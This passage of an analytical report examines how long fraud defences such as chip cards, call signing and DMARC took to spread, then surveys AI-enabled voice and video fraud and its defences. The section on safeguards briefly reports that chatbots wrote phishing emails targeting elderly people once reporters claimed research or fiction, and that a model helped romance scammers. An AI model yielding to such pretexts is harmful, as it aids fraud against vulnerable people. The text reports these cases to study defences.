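| Chip cards, France | By 1987 | 1986 (1 before) | None | By 1992 (5 at most) | By 1995 (8 at most) |
| Security thread, US $100 notes | 1989 | By 1985 (at least 4 before) | None | By end of 1999 (10 at most) | 1998 (9) |
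| Phone authentication, US | 1990 | 1994 (4) | None | After November 1998 (more than 8, censored) | 1997 (7) |
| Name check on payments, UK | May 2008 | 2017 (9) | 2020 (12) | 2020 (12) | 2021 (13) |
| Chip cards, US | By about 2002 | 1994 (8 before) | October 2015 (13) | 2017 or 2018 (15 to 16) | 2016 (14) |
| Signed calls, US | September 2004 | February 2018 (13) | June 2021 (17) | July 2026 (22) | 2022 (17 to 18) |
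| Strict DMARC policy, top 100,000 domains | Autumn 2003 | January 2012 (8) | October 2017 for US federal agencies (14); none for most domains | Not by August 2026 (more than 22, censored) | No fall in losses by 2024 (more than 20, censored) |

The share of calls arriving signed passed half in July 2026, rising to 54.3% (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026*, 2026) from 48.8% in June (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026*, 2026). It had come within a point of half in October 2024, but then had the largest monthly drop in the series (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2024*, 2024). The share was 42.3% as recently as April 2026 (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026*, 2026), and after rising 12 points in three months it could fall again.

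In at least three rows (phones, American chip cards and signed calls), fraud began to fall before the defence reached half coverage. The reason is fairly clear for phones, since carriers put stopgap equipment in the cities with the most cloning. In the other two, either criminals had used the early adopters most, or something else caused part of the fall.

### Where the time went

The lag to half coverage has three stages. Invention lasts from the fraud's emergence until a workable defence exists. Agreement then lasts until a rule or an industry decision gives adopters a timetable, and rollout lasts from that point until the defence reaches half coverage.

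| Rollout | Invention | Agreement | Rollout | Longest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cards, UK | 0 | 0 | 2 to 4 | Rollout |
| Chip cards, France | 0 | 0 | 5 at most | Rollout |
| Security thread | 0 | 1 | 9 at most | Rollout |
| Phone authentication | 4 | 0 | More than 4 | Rollout |
| Name check | 9 | 2 | 1 | Invention |
| Chip cards, US | 0 | 9 | 6 to 7 | Agreement |
| Signed calls | 13 | 2 | 7 | Invention |
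| Strict DMARC policy | 8 | More than 14, unfinished | No general timetable | Agreement |

The rollouts took between one and nine years, but the time before they began ranged from nothing to more than 22 years. Most of the difference between fast and slow defences therefore arose before anyone had a timetable. Carriers took about as long to install call signing as American banks and shops took to adopt chip cards, but the carriers started 15 years after the fraud emerged, compared with nine years for the banks and shops.

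Some of those years were also not really spent on invention. Comparing a typed name with the name on an account needs no new technology. Digital signatures were already decades old in 2004, and the 13 years before call signing went mostly on designing a format that survives the trip between carriers and deciding who may vouch for a number. The industry settled who may vouch only in 2018, when it set up the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority. That body's annual report, STI-GA (2026), says the scheme was left to industry partly because industry could react quickly. Industry took a long time to produce a working scheme, though it may be quicker than a regulator at changing one.

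### Who bore the loss

Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them are not the people who suffer from the failure. In their main example, American banks had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and the customer was mistaken. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to moral hazard, because British bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless. Drawing on legal theory, they recommend giving liability to whoever can best manage the risk.

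The table below sets this explanation beside four others.

| Rollout | Did those who had to pay for the defence bear the loss? | Who could set the timetable? | Did a partial rollout help its adopters? | Did old equipment get in the way? | Did a rule force it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cards, UK | Banks yes, shops not until 2005 | One trade body | Yes, at home | Yes, terminals | Yes |
| Chip cards, France | Unclear | The banks jointly | Yes, at home | Yes, terminals | No |
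| Security thread | No | The Treasury | Yes | Yes, old notes | No |
| Phone authentication | Yes | One trade body and each carrier | Yes | Yes, old handsets | No |
| Name check | Mostly not | A regulator and six banking groups | Only if both banks took part | No | Yes |
| Chip cards, US | Banks yes, shops no | Rival card networks | Only where card and terminal both had chips | Yes, terminals and fuel pumps | Yes |
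| Signed calls | No | Nobody until Congress acted | Only if every link took part | Yes, non-internet links | Yes |
| Strict DMARC policy | Mostly not | Each domain owner | Yes, for the owner's own name | No | Rarely |

Anderson and Moore's argument explains much of the difference in speed. Phone companies paid for cloned calls, and they bought expensive equipment though no law required it. Most domain owners and phone companies lose little when somebody forges an email or a caller ID, and the defences against those two frauds were the slowest in the table. The British refund rule is the best support for the argument, because the banks that received the most fraudulent payments cut them sharply once they had to share the cost.

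But American banks bore most of the loss from counterfeit cards and still reached half coverage with chips more than a decade after the British. Each party's share of the cost also mattered. American merchants faced about three-quarters of the bill for chips, while most of the savings would go to the banks. The Treasury lost nothing when a shopkeeper accepted a copied note, but it acted anyway because its job was to protect the currency.

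Anderson and Moore also distinguish systems that depend on the weakest member's effort from systems that depend on everyone's combined effort. If each family in a medieval city guards one stretch of the wall, the city is only as safe as the laziest family makes it. If the city fights a war of attrition, every family's effort adds something. Adding members therefore makes a system like the wall less reliable and a system like the war more reliable. Call signing resembles the wall, since one careless carrier can sign a fraudster's calls or drop a signature. The FCC wrote in May 2026 that its measures are only as effective as the companies that implement them. Phone fingerprinting resembled the war of attrition, because each carrier's equipment stopped clones in its own territory.

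### Why it rarely pays to go first

The most explicit theory of adoption comes from Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. In their model each user pays a fixed cost to adopt a defence and gets a benefit that grows, or at least never shrinks, as others adopt it. Users adopt once the benefit exceeds the cost. To draw the curve, Ozment and Schechter assume that the benefit rises quickly at first and then more slowly. If x is the fraction of users who have adopted and M is the benefit to each when everybody has, the benefit is

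B(x) = ln(1 + (e<sup>M</sup> − 1)x)

Suppose M is 3 and the cost is 1, in any unit. Benefit equals cost when x is (e − 1)/(e<sup>3</sup> − 1), or 1.72/19.1 = 9%. Below this tipping point, an adopter loses money, so nobody starts, even though everyone would gain if they all adopted together. Above it, adoption continues without help.

A defence that proves who sent a message has a higher tipping point, because the receiver must decide what to do with messages that carry no proof. Accepting them lets in forgers, who simply leave the proof out. Refusing them cuts the receiver off from honest people who have not adopted the defence yet. Suppose that losing contact with all honest people would cost 3, so that refusing costs 3(1 − x). The total cost is then 1 + 3(1 − x), and the benefit does not exceed it until x reaches 53%. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a modest cost of refusal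 moves the tipping point from a tenth of users to more than half.

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a defence past the tipping point: requiring everyone to use it, requiring some users to, bundling it with something people want, subsidising it, coordinating adoption by a group, and designing it to be useful within a single organisation. SSH, a secure way of logging in to a distant computer, spread in the last of these ways, because a firm got nearly the whole benefit from using it on its own machines. Card companies required online merchants, but not other sites, to use HTTPS, which secures websites. By 2006 at most about 300,000 sites used it, when .com alone had 40 million names. HTTPS became normal later, after a non-profit organisation began to give away the certificates it needs and browsers began to warn about sites without them.

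Several defences in the table fit Ozment and Schechter's model. Fingerprinting spread as SSH did, one carrier at a time. Britain's banks coordinated through their trade body. Carriers that receive unsigned calls face the choice in the model, and nearly all let the calls through.

Email fits less well. Ozment and Schechter thought the special difficulty would largely disappear if senders could publish a trustworthy statement that they always prove their identity, because receivers could then refuse unproven messages in those senders' names and still accept other unproven mail. A DMARC record with a reject policy is such a statement, but after 14 years only 37% of the top 100,000 domains have a strict DMARC record. Publishing one solves the receiver's problem, but the sender still risks having its own mail blocked.

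For *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017), Hu, Peng and Wang wrote to the administrators of 4,000 popular domains, and nine replied. Of the eight whose settings could be checked, seven ran all three tests (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) on incoming mail, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records for others to use. One administrator explained that a mail provider has little reason to publish its own record but strong reason to want others to publish theirs. Hu and colleagues also adapted the model to domains that send no mail, whose benefit is the same however many others adopt. If that benefit starts below the cost, wider adoption cannot raise it, so these domains have no tipping point.

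Nine volunteers are weak evidence, but the effect of partial rules supports the same conclusion. US federal agencies complied with the 2017 order, but almost nobody else followed. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* found valid DMARC records on 4.6% of the million most popular domains that year and 5.1% in 2018.

Ozment and Schechter also expected that a rule for government agencies, subsidised software and bundling would together be enough to spread DNSSEC, which signs the entries in the internet's directory, among those who would benefit, though they were unsure how fast. By 2017 about 1% of .com, .net and .org domains had attempted to deploy it. In 2025, more than 30 years after its invention, Misell, Steurer and colleagues were still studying a way to get it started in *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals*. Ozment and Schechter's model is good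 at explaining why a defence stalls but much weaker at predicting which remedy will work. It can't be used to predict how long adoption takes, because it assumes that users adopt instantly.

It also leaves out how criminals respond. Anderson and Moore cite work in which one person's protection can discourage others from buying their own, as when people skip a vaccination because their neighbours have had it. Chip cards had the opposite effect, because each country that adopted them pushed fraud towards those that had not. This raised the benefit of adopting chips until the Netherlands and then the United States adopted them too.

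### Few deciders, old equipment and rules

Of the five explanations, who could set the timetable best separates the fast defences from the slow ones. In the five fastest cases, one body or a small group could set it. In the three slowest, rival card networks, thousands of carriers or millions of domain owners had to act, and nobody had authority over all of them at the start. The number of firms that had to do the work matters less, since every British shop that took cards needed a new terminal and Britain was still the fastest.

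If having a central decider made no difference to speed, the chance that the three rows without one would also be the three slowest is 1 in 56. (This assumes that phone authentication reached half coverage within 15 years, which the switch to digital phones makes nearly certain.) But the table tries five explanations, which raises the chance of such a match to about 1 in 11. The rows were also classified after the lags were known, which weakens the evidence further.

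The seven largest American carriers sign most of the call traffic they exchange, while smaller carriers, under the same law and standard, sign little of theirs. This is what we would expect if defences spread faster when fewer organisations have to decide to adopt them. But smaller carriers also run more old equipment, which TNS (2026) blames for the gap, and its figures can't be used to separate the two explanations.

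Defences that had to wait for old equipment to wear out or be replaced took years from the start of their timetables to reach half coverage. But old equipment cannot explain the longest delay. The slowest of the eight defences is a strict DMARC policy, which requires only a line of text in a public directory.

Four of the five fastest defences reached half coverage with no rule or within about a year of one, while the slow ones needed acts of Congress and liability shifts. Governments and card networks impose rules after voluntary adoption has failed, so this pattern doesn't show that rules cause delay.

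Rules work quickly on a short list of supervised organisations, but they have done less where the list is long or where the rule accepts a token effort. Since 2018 the Netherlands has required central-government IT projects to use DMARC or explain publicly why not. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), reported coverage exceeds 95%, and public bodies in Denmark are close to full adoption after a 2023 order to move to DMARC's "reject" policy. Among domains in general, the *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found a DMARC record on only 3%, and half of those had a policy of taking no action on mail that failed the check.

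### A survival estimate

A Kaplan-Meier estimate, the usual way to handle unfinished cases, gives the share of rollouts still short of half coverage after each number of years. Each time a rollout reaches half coverage, the estimate multiplies the previous share by the fraction of remaining rollouts that did not. An unfinished rollout counts as remaining until its last known date. Where the table gives a range, the calculation uses the longest lag.

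| Years since emergence | What happened | Rollouts remaining | Fraction that continued | Share still short of half coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Chip cards, UK | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 5 | Chip cards, France | 7 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 8 | Phone authentication drops out (censored) | 6 | | 75% |
| 10 | Security thread | 5 | 4/5 | 60% |
| 12 | Name check | 4 | 3/4 | 45% |
| 16 | Chip cards, US | 3 | 2/3 | 30% |
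| 22 | Signed calls | 2 | 1/2 | 15% |
| Over 22 | Strict DMARC policy drops out (censored) | 1 | | 15% |

The median lag is 12 years, the point at which the estimated share of defences still short of half coverage first falls to half or below. The lags run from 4 years to more than 22. Without the two censored rows, the median would be 10 years. The estimated chance of reaching half coverage is 25% within five years and 40% within ten.

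With so few rows, these percentages are very rough. The standard formula for the uncertainty puts the share still short of half coverage after 12 years anywhere between about 8% and 82%. The median also moves when one input changes:

| Change | Median lag (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Leave out UK chip cards, French chip cards, the security thread or the name check | 16 |
| Leave out any one of the other four | 12 |
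| Count the 1996 banknote design instead of the thread | 15 |
| Start British and American card skimming in 1987, and note copying in 1985 | 19 |
| Start American card skimming in 2008, and tricked payments in 2016 | 10 |

The estimate depends more on the choice of emergence date than on any single case, and that date also has the weakest evidence. The estimate supports a statement like "about a decade or two, with a wide spread", but nothing more precise. The median is 10 years for the five cases where a central decider could set the timetable and 22 years for the three without one. That gap is larger than any change in the table above, though three cases are weak evidence of how long such defences usually take.

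### Missing cases and related cases

The eight rows are there because people remember frauds that grew large and defences that acquired a name. The table therefore leaves out two kinds of case. Some frauds ended before they became famous, such as tumbling, a phone trick that carriers nearly eliminated by checking numbers before connecting a call. Others, which may include email from lookalike domains, have never been countered at scale, so there is no rollout date to record.

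The two omissions bias the median in opposite directions. Adding four hypothetical frauds whose defences reached half coverage after one year would cut the median from 12 years to 5. Adding four whose defences were still below half coverage after 30 years would raise it to 22. Adding two of each would leave the median at 12, but the share of rollouts unfinished after 22 years would rise from 15% to 29%. Nobody knows how many of each kind exist. The median might be about right by luck, but the true spread is almost certainly wider than the spread in the table.

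The rows are also not independent. Three of them describe chip cards, Britain and the United States used the same EMV standard, and Britain's success helped to send fraud to America, so counting them as three separate pieces of evidence overstates how much is known. Keeping only the British or the French chip-card row leaves the median at 12 years, but keeping only the American one raises it to 16. The rows also come from three rich countries with good records, and nearly all the measurements of the defences' effects come from the industries that paid for them or sold them.

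### Displacement

The last column of the first table shows when each targeted fraud fell, but victims may not have lost less money overall, because fraudsters could have switched to other frauds. Criminologists have studied this kind of displacement for decades, mostly for crimes such as burglary and car theft. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Of 574 observations, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed the opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell in places or forms that the project did not cover. Thirteen of the studies allowed a comparison between the crime that moved to other places and the overall reduction, and the displaced crime was usually smaller.

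So displacement is neither inevitable nor usually complete. Fraud may still be more prone to it than the average crime, because someone with stolen card details needs only another website, whereas a burglar who finds better locks has to travel to another street. Among the six cases, card fraud clearly moved to online purchases and foreign cash machines. Yet total British card fraud halved as a share of spending, and other phone fraud probably replaced less than half of the carriers' losses to cloning.

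A defence can also succeed while total fraud rises. Suppose two routes each cost victims £100 million a year. A defence cuts losses on the first by £80 million, but £30 million of that moves to the second. Losses on the second would have grown to £180 million anyway because more people use it, so they reach £210 million. Total losses rise 15%, from £200 million to £230 million. Without the defence they would have reached £280 million, so it saved £50 million.

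Real cases are harder because nobody can observe what the figure would have been without the defence. Total American card fraud, for example, rose in the first full year after the liability shift, although in-person fraud fell. How much of that rise came from displaced counterfeiters depends on how fast online fraud would have grown anyway, and estimates of that are guesses. Robocalls pose the same problem. Americans received just over 4.25 billion in June 2026, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026), compared with an average of about 4.7 billion a month in early 2025. The count includes lawful calls and does not show which callers had switched from forging numbers to renting real ones.

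## AI-enabled fraud and its defences so far

A forecast for AI-enabled fraud needs a starting date, and there are several candidates. Section 8 showed how much the median lag depends on that date.

### Choosing a starting date

The earliest reported voice-clone fraud on a company dates from March 2019. The head of a British energy firm took a call from someone whose voice and accent sounded like those of his boss at the German parent company, and sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The Wall Street Journal reported the case that August, relying on the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. The insurer believed the caller had used voice software, but it published no recording, so the caller may have been a skilled human mimic.

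A larger theft followed in early 2020, when a manager approved transfers of $35 million after a call in a director's voice. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, dates the theft to October 2021, which is when Forbes reported it. Neither case shows that ordinary criminals could clone a voice.

That changed in January 2023, when ElevenLabs opened a public test of a service that could copy a voice from about a minute of speech. Within days people were using it to fake recordings of celebrities saying abusive things. The company then restricted cloning to paying customers, but its cheapest plan cost about $5 a month. The service made voices easy to fake, as Star38 had done for caller ID, so January 2023 is the best date for the emergence of voice-clone fraud.

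Convincing video came about a year later. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Hong Kong police put the loss at HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million. Jagtiani and colleagues put it at HK$25 million, or US$3.2 million, but they seem to have confused the currencies, because the CNN headline they cite gives the loss as 25 million US dollars. The police thought the criminals had prepared the footage beforehand, so the fakes probably could not respond to the employee.

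Among AI-enabled frauds, it is hardest to establish a start date for automated scam agents, which hold the conversation themselves. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams*, built phone agents on an OpenAI voice model. The agents completed 36% of the scams they attempted, at an average cost of $0.75 per success. But the researchers played the victims and did as they were told, so the test measured whether an agent could get through a bank's website, not whether it could deceive anyone. Gressel and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, came closer to a real scam by having participants chat for a week with either a person or an AI agent posing as a new friend. At the end, 46% went along with the agent's request, while 18% did so for the person. The study was small, and the request was harmless.

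Today's models are much more capable than the 2024 one, so a lack of capability is probably not what limits criminals. There is less evidence that criminals are actually using them. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), prosecutors in New York announced charges in November 2026 against three people accused of stealing about $129 million from companies. The indictment alleges that they emailed accounting staff in a chief executive's name, then used AI to mimic the executive's voice, and sometimes face, on a call. It alleges that they then sent the employee to a "lawyer", played by one of the defendants himself from a handwritten script. If the allegations are true, one of the largest known AI frauds still relied on people for much of the talking.

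| Candidate starting point | Date | Whole years to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First reported voice-clone fraud on a company | March 2019 | 7 |
| Cheap public voice cloning | January 2023 | 3 |
| Large theft by fake video call | January 2024 | 2 |
| Routine use of automated scam agents | Not established | |

The lags below start in January 2023. Starting from the 2019 case would add almost four years to each.

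### The FBI's first count

The totals in section 1, 22,364 complaints and $893 million, come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which also breaks down the losses by type.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses, 2025 | All losses, 2025 | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
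| Fake technical support | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $893.3 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses. "Distress" calls, in which a scammer uses a clone of a relative's voice to beg for money, get far more press attention but cost victims just over $5 million.

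The $893 million count could be too low because victims may not notice AI. The FBI argues that many victims must have missed it, since AI came up in only $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) repeats the argument and calls the count a minimum. The reasoning is circular, because the share would be the same if criminals had used AI in only 7% of those scams.

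The New York indictment is better evidence that the FBI undercounts AI-enabled fraud. The FBI attributes $30 million of business email compromise losses in 2025 to AI. The three defendants alone allegedly took $129 million in just over a year and a half, or roughly $80 million a year. Some of their victims were British and may never have complained to the FBI, but the gap is large enough to suggest that its figure misses a lot.

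The count could also be too high. The FBI applies its "AI Related" label to any complaint that mentions AI. The label would cover a victim of a fake "AI trading" platform even if the criminals wrote every message by hand, and such pitches are most likely in investment scams, where most of the losses are. The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. Its categories add up to 13,496 complaints, which leaves 8,868 AI-related complaints, or 40%, with no listed type, compared with 24% of all complaints. Some of these 8,868 may be complaints about AI rather than reports of fraud, but they account for only about $95 million of the losses.

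One error therefore produces an undercount and the other an overcount, and nobody has measured either. The undercount is probably larger for business email compromise, but it is hard to guess which is larger for investment scams.

Other figures add little to the FBI's. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate of $6.3 billion in AI-enabled fraud. Both this estimate and the federation's estimate for all internet crime are about seven times the FBI's figures. The federation seems to have used the same multiplier for unreported crime in both, which doesn't correct for victims who report a scam but don't realise it involved AI. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of financial institutions faced fraud attempts, but it covers payment fraud of every kind. Seth's *When your voice is no longer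 proof* (2026) reports that India recorded about 2.8 million cyber-fraud complaints in 2025 and has no separate national figure for voice cloning.

### What criminals discuss on Dread

Criminals' own conversations are another way to follow the spread. For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network. The material dates from February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to a stage of fraud, from hacking tools and stolen cards to forged documents, bank fraud and laundering, then searched for 32 AI-related expressions, including "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and the names of chatbots that criminals sell to one another.

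Only 1,102 items (0.3%) matched. Matches rose twentyfold, from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 29.1 a month afterwards. (Sundriyal and colleagues divide the later total by 35 months, but their data cover about 38 months after the release, which gives a nineteenfold rise.) The hacking community produced 62% of the matches.

Discussion of AI reached the last two stages late. AI was first mentioned in the bank-fraud community in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the laundering community in February 2025, 27 months after. Sundriyal and colleagues offer these delays as a preliminary estimate of how long a new tool takes to spread from people who discuss techniques to people who move money.

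The delays rest on three mentions among 6,467 items in the bank-fraud community and five among 11,231 items in the laundering community. If activity was steady and the three bank-fraud mentions fell at random over 38 months, the chance that all three came after month 18 is (20/38)<sup>3</sup>, or about 1 in 7, so that delay could easily be luck. The chance that all five laundering mentions came after month 27 is much lower, well under 1 in 100, unless they came from the same one or two conversations.

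Forum discussion is also a poor measure of how much criminals use AI. Arup lost its $25.6 million four months before anyone in Dread's bank-fraud community mentioned AI. Gangs with a profitable method have little reason to describe it on a forum that researchers and police can read. Sundriyal and colleagues studied only one English-language forum. They accept that they can't tell whether AI is of limited use in these stages, hasn't been adopted yet, or is used but not mentioned.

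The study is good evidence for the narrower claim that people who discuss criminal tools took up AI quickly. By 2026 AI was an ordinary topic in the hacking community, where posts about it drew no more replies than other posts, but it had not become a common topic among people who discuss getting money out of banks. That fits the British cases in section 7, since a cloned voice doesn't give a criminal an account to receive the money.

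### Legal rules

The best-known rule is the FCC's ruling of February 2024, which came within weeks of the fake Biden calls. A 1991 law forbids most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, and the commission decided that an AI-generated voice is artificial. State attorneys general and recipients can therefore sue the callers for $500 to $1,500 a call. The ruling took effect at once, 13 months after cheap voice cloning arrived. That was very fast compared with the other six frauds, and was possible because the commission only had to interpret an existing law.

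The ruling probably has little effect on fraud. A criminal who fakes a kidnapping is already committing a serious crime, and the FCC struggles to collect fines even from companies it can find. The ruling matters more for identifiable callers, such as political campaigns, but it may not last for them. In October 2026 the FCC sought comment on a request to loosen the limits on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Considers Allows Political Robocalls Before Midterms, Including AI-Created* (2026) reported that a decision could come as early as the end of that month. More lawful AI calls would make it harder to treat a synthetic voice as a sign of crime.

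In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission proposed extending its ban on impersonating businesses and government bodies, which took effect that April, to the impersonation of individuals. It also proposed making firms liable if they supply a tool when they know, or have reason to know, that the customer will use it to impersonate people.

Other governments have focused on labels. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and India tightened its rules on labelling and traceability in 2026. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gave AI companies until August 2026 to put machine-readable marks on synthetic output, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give existing systems until February 2027. Companies that want to stay in business have to follow these laws, but gangs can use tools that don't label their output.

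Prosecutors have brought charges without AI-specific laws. The three New York defendants are charged with wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, and the more serious counts each carry up to 20 years in prison.

### Safeguards in AI models

Developers of chatbots and voice tools try to stop misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests and watching accounts for suspicious patterns. Some voice services also ask for proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning. For example, a service can ask the customer to read out a sentence it has just generated. Someone who has only a recording from social media can't supply that sentence in the speaker's voice.

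Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical barrier to cloning a voice without consent. Their customers only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made cloning without consent harder, though the testers found ways around their checks.

Chatbots' refusals are also easy to get round. In September 2025, Reuters reporters and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, asked six leading chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots often refused at first but wrote the emails when the reporters claimed to be doing research or writing a novel. The reporters sent some of the emails to 108 elderly volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a bot on the messaging service Telegram, with more than 10,000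 monthly users, had used its model Claude to help romance scammers write emotionally convincing replies.

Monitoring accounts is probably more useful than refusing individual requests, because a request for a polite payment reminder looks innocent until the same account has made a thousand of them in different executives' names. AI companies publish the cases they catch but can't count the ones they miss, so nobody knows what share they catch.

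Both methods depend on the criminal using the company's service. Coqui's XTTS, which anyone could download in 2023, copied a voice from a six-second sample. A company can't suspend the account of someone who runs such a model on their own computer. Withholding a model doesn't help much either once others are available. OpenAI announced a voice-cloning model in March 2024 and held back general release because of the risk of misuse, but ElevenLabs had opened its service to the public more than a year earlier. In Toner's terms, the adaptation buffer for voice cloning had already ended, so OpenAI's decision could not lengthen it.

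### Detecting synthetic voices and video

A detector is usually a model trained on many real and fake recordings to tell them apart, often by traces too faint for a listener to hear. Detection is harder on the phone because ordinary phone lines discard the highest and lowest frequencies, which contain some of these traces. Criminals can also use newer voice generators than the ones the detector was trained on.

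*People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that unaided listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised synthetic voices as synthetic only about 60% of the time, and guessing would score 50%.

Deepfake-detection software is less accurate outside the laboratory. Chandra and colleagues (2025) built a test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, from fakes that circulated online in 2024. Leading open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on it than on older test sets, by a standard measure of accuracy. Commercial products did better but did not match trained forensic analysts. A bank that chooses a detector by its laboratory score is therefore likely to find it less accurate in use.

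Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a bank takes a million calls, 100 of them with cloned voices, and its detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real callers. It flags 90 clones and 9,999 customers, so only about 1 alarm in 112 is correct. (These numbers are invented, but the real share of cloned calls is probably low too.) The same detector is well worth using on calls that ask the finance department to move $20 million, because such calls are few and checking a false alarm takes only a few minutes.

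Banks can buy detectors now, and the Indian government is funding projects that include real-time detection on calls, according to Seth. Nobody publishes what share of calls detectors check.

### Provenance marks

Provenance methods instead mark content at its source, so that nobody has to spot a fake afterwards. There are two main methods. Content Credentials, a standard that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others developed, attaches a record of who or what made a file, signed with the digital signatures that section 1 describes. Its first version came out in January 2022, a year before cheap voice cloning. A watermark changes the sound or picture in a pattern that people don't notice but software can find. Google has added one, called SynthID, to output from its own models since 2023.

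The record is easy to lose. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was synthetic, and only in the description, where few viewers look. Signed phone calls similarly lose their signatures on old network links, but the platforms could have kept the record.

Watermarks survive copying better, but deliberate attacks can defeat them. Researchers who compared audio watermarks in 2025 found none that withstood every kind of distortion they tried. Some downloadable voice models add a watermark, but a user with modest skills can delete the step that adds it.

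For fraud, the more basic problem is that an unmarked voice proves nothing, because real callers' voices carry no mark and criminals will choose tools that leave none. In section 8's terms, people accept unmarked content because refusing it would cut them off from nearly everybody. Provenance can help newspapers check photographs and platforms label the fake celebrity advertisements that are a real part of investment fraud, but it does almost nothing for someone answering the phone.

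### Screening on the handset

Phone makers can act without the agreement of carriers or toolmakers, since the software runs on the customer's own device. In November 2024 Google began testing a feature on its Pixel phones that monitors calls and warns the user if the conversation follows a pattern typical of fraud, such as a caller claiming to be from a bank and urging the customer to move money quickly. The audio stays on the phone. Because the feature checks what the caller says, not how the voice sounds, even a perfect voice clone would not help a fraudster avoid detection.

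In September 2025 Apple introduced a simpler defence, call screening, which asks unknown callers for their name and reason for calling and shows the answer before the phone rings. This deters mass robocalls, but an automated agent could easily answer the question, and a criminal might avoid the screening by forging a number in the victim's contacts. Call signing should catch such forgeries, but many calls still arrive unsigned.

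Few people had this protection at first. Google launched its feature on a small share of phones, with the setting off by default, and Apple's users also have to turn screening on. Google has since extended its feature to more countries. The published evidence of effectiveness comes from Google, chiefly a 2025 survey it commissioned in which Android users were more likely than iPhone users to report a week without scam texts. The finding covers only texts, and Android and iPhone owners differ in other ways.

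When Google previewed the feature in 2024, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, raised a serious objection. She warned that software used to listen for fraud could later be used to listen for other things, such as calls about abortion. Leaving the feature off by default partly addresses that worry, but it leaves out the people most likely to need it.

### Voice recognition at banks

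Many banks used to accept a customer's voice as a password. The system stored a numerical summary of the customer's voice and compared each caller's voice with it. This worked well for a time. HSBC credited the method with protecting £249 million of British customers' money in one year. It was surely safer than asking for a mother's maiden name.

Cheap voice cloning undermined voice authentication almost at once. In February 2023, a month after the ElevenLabs test opened, the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account. The same year, Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo showed that an attacker could defeat some voice authentication systems with up to 99% success within six attempts. In November 2024 a BBC reporter used a cloned voice to pass the checks at Santander and Halifax.

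Banks have been slower to abandon voice authentication than one might expect, given that each can do so without anyone else's cooperation. In March 2024 OpenAI urged them to phase it out, yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that some institutions still accepted a voice as proof of identity. Banks seldom announce such changes, so the share that still accept voices is unknown. Advice also conflicts. SecureWorld recommended in April 2026 that firms give voice verification "renewed attention", while Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI* warns that deepfakes can get past face and fingerprint checks too. Jagtiani and colleagues cite an American Banker report of March 2026 on $300 AI kits that criminals use to get round banks' security, so replacing the voice with a selfie may not help for long.

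### Checks that ignore the voice

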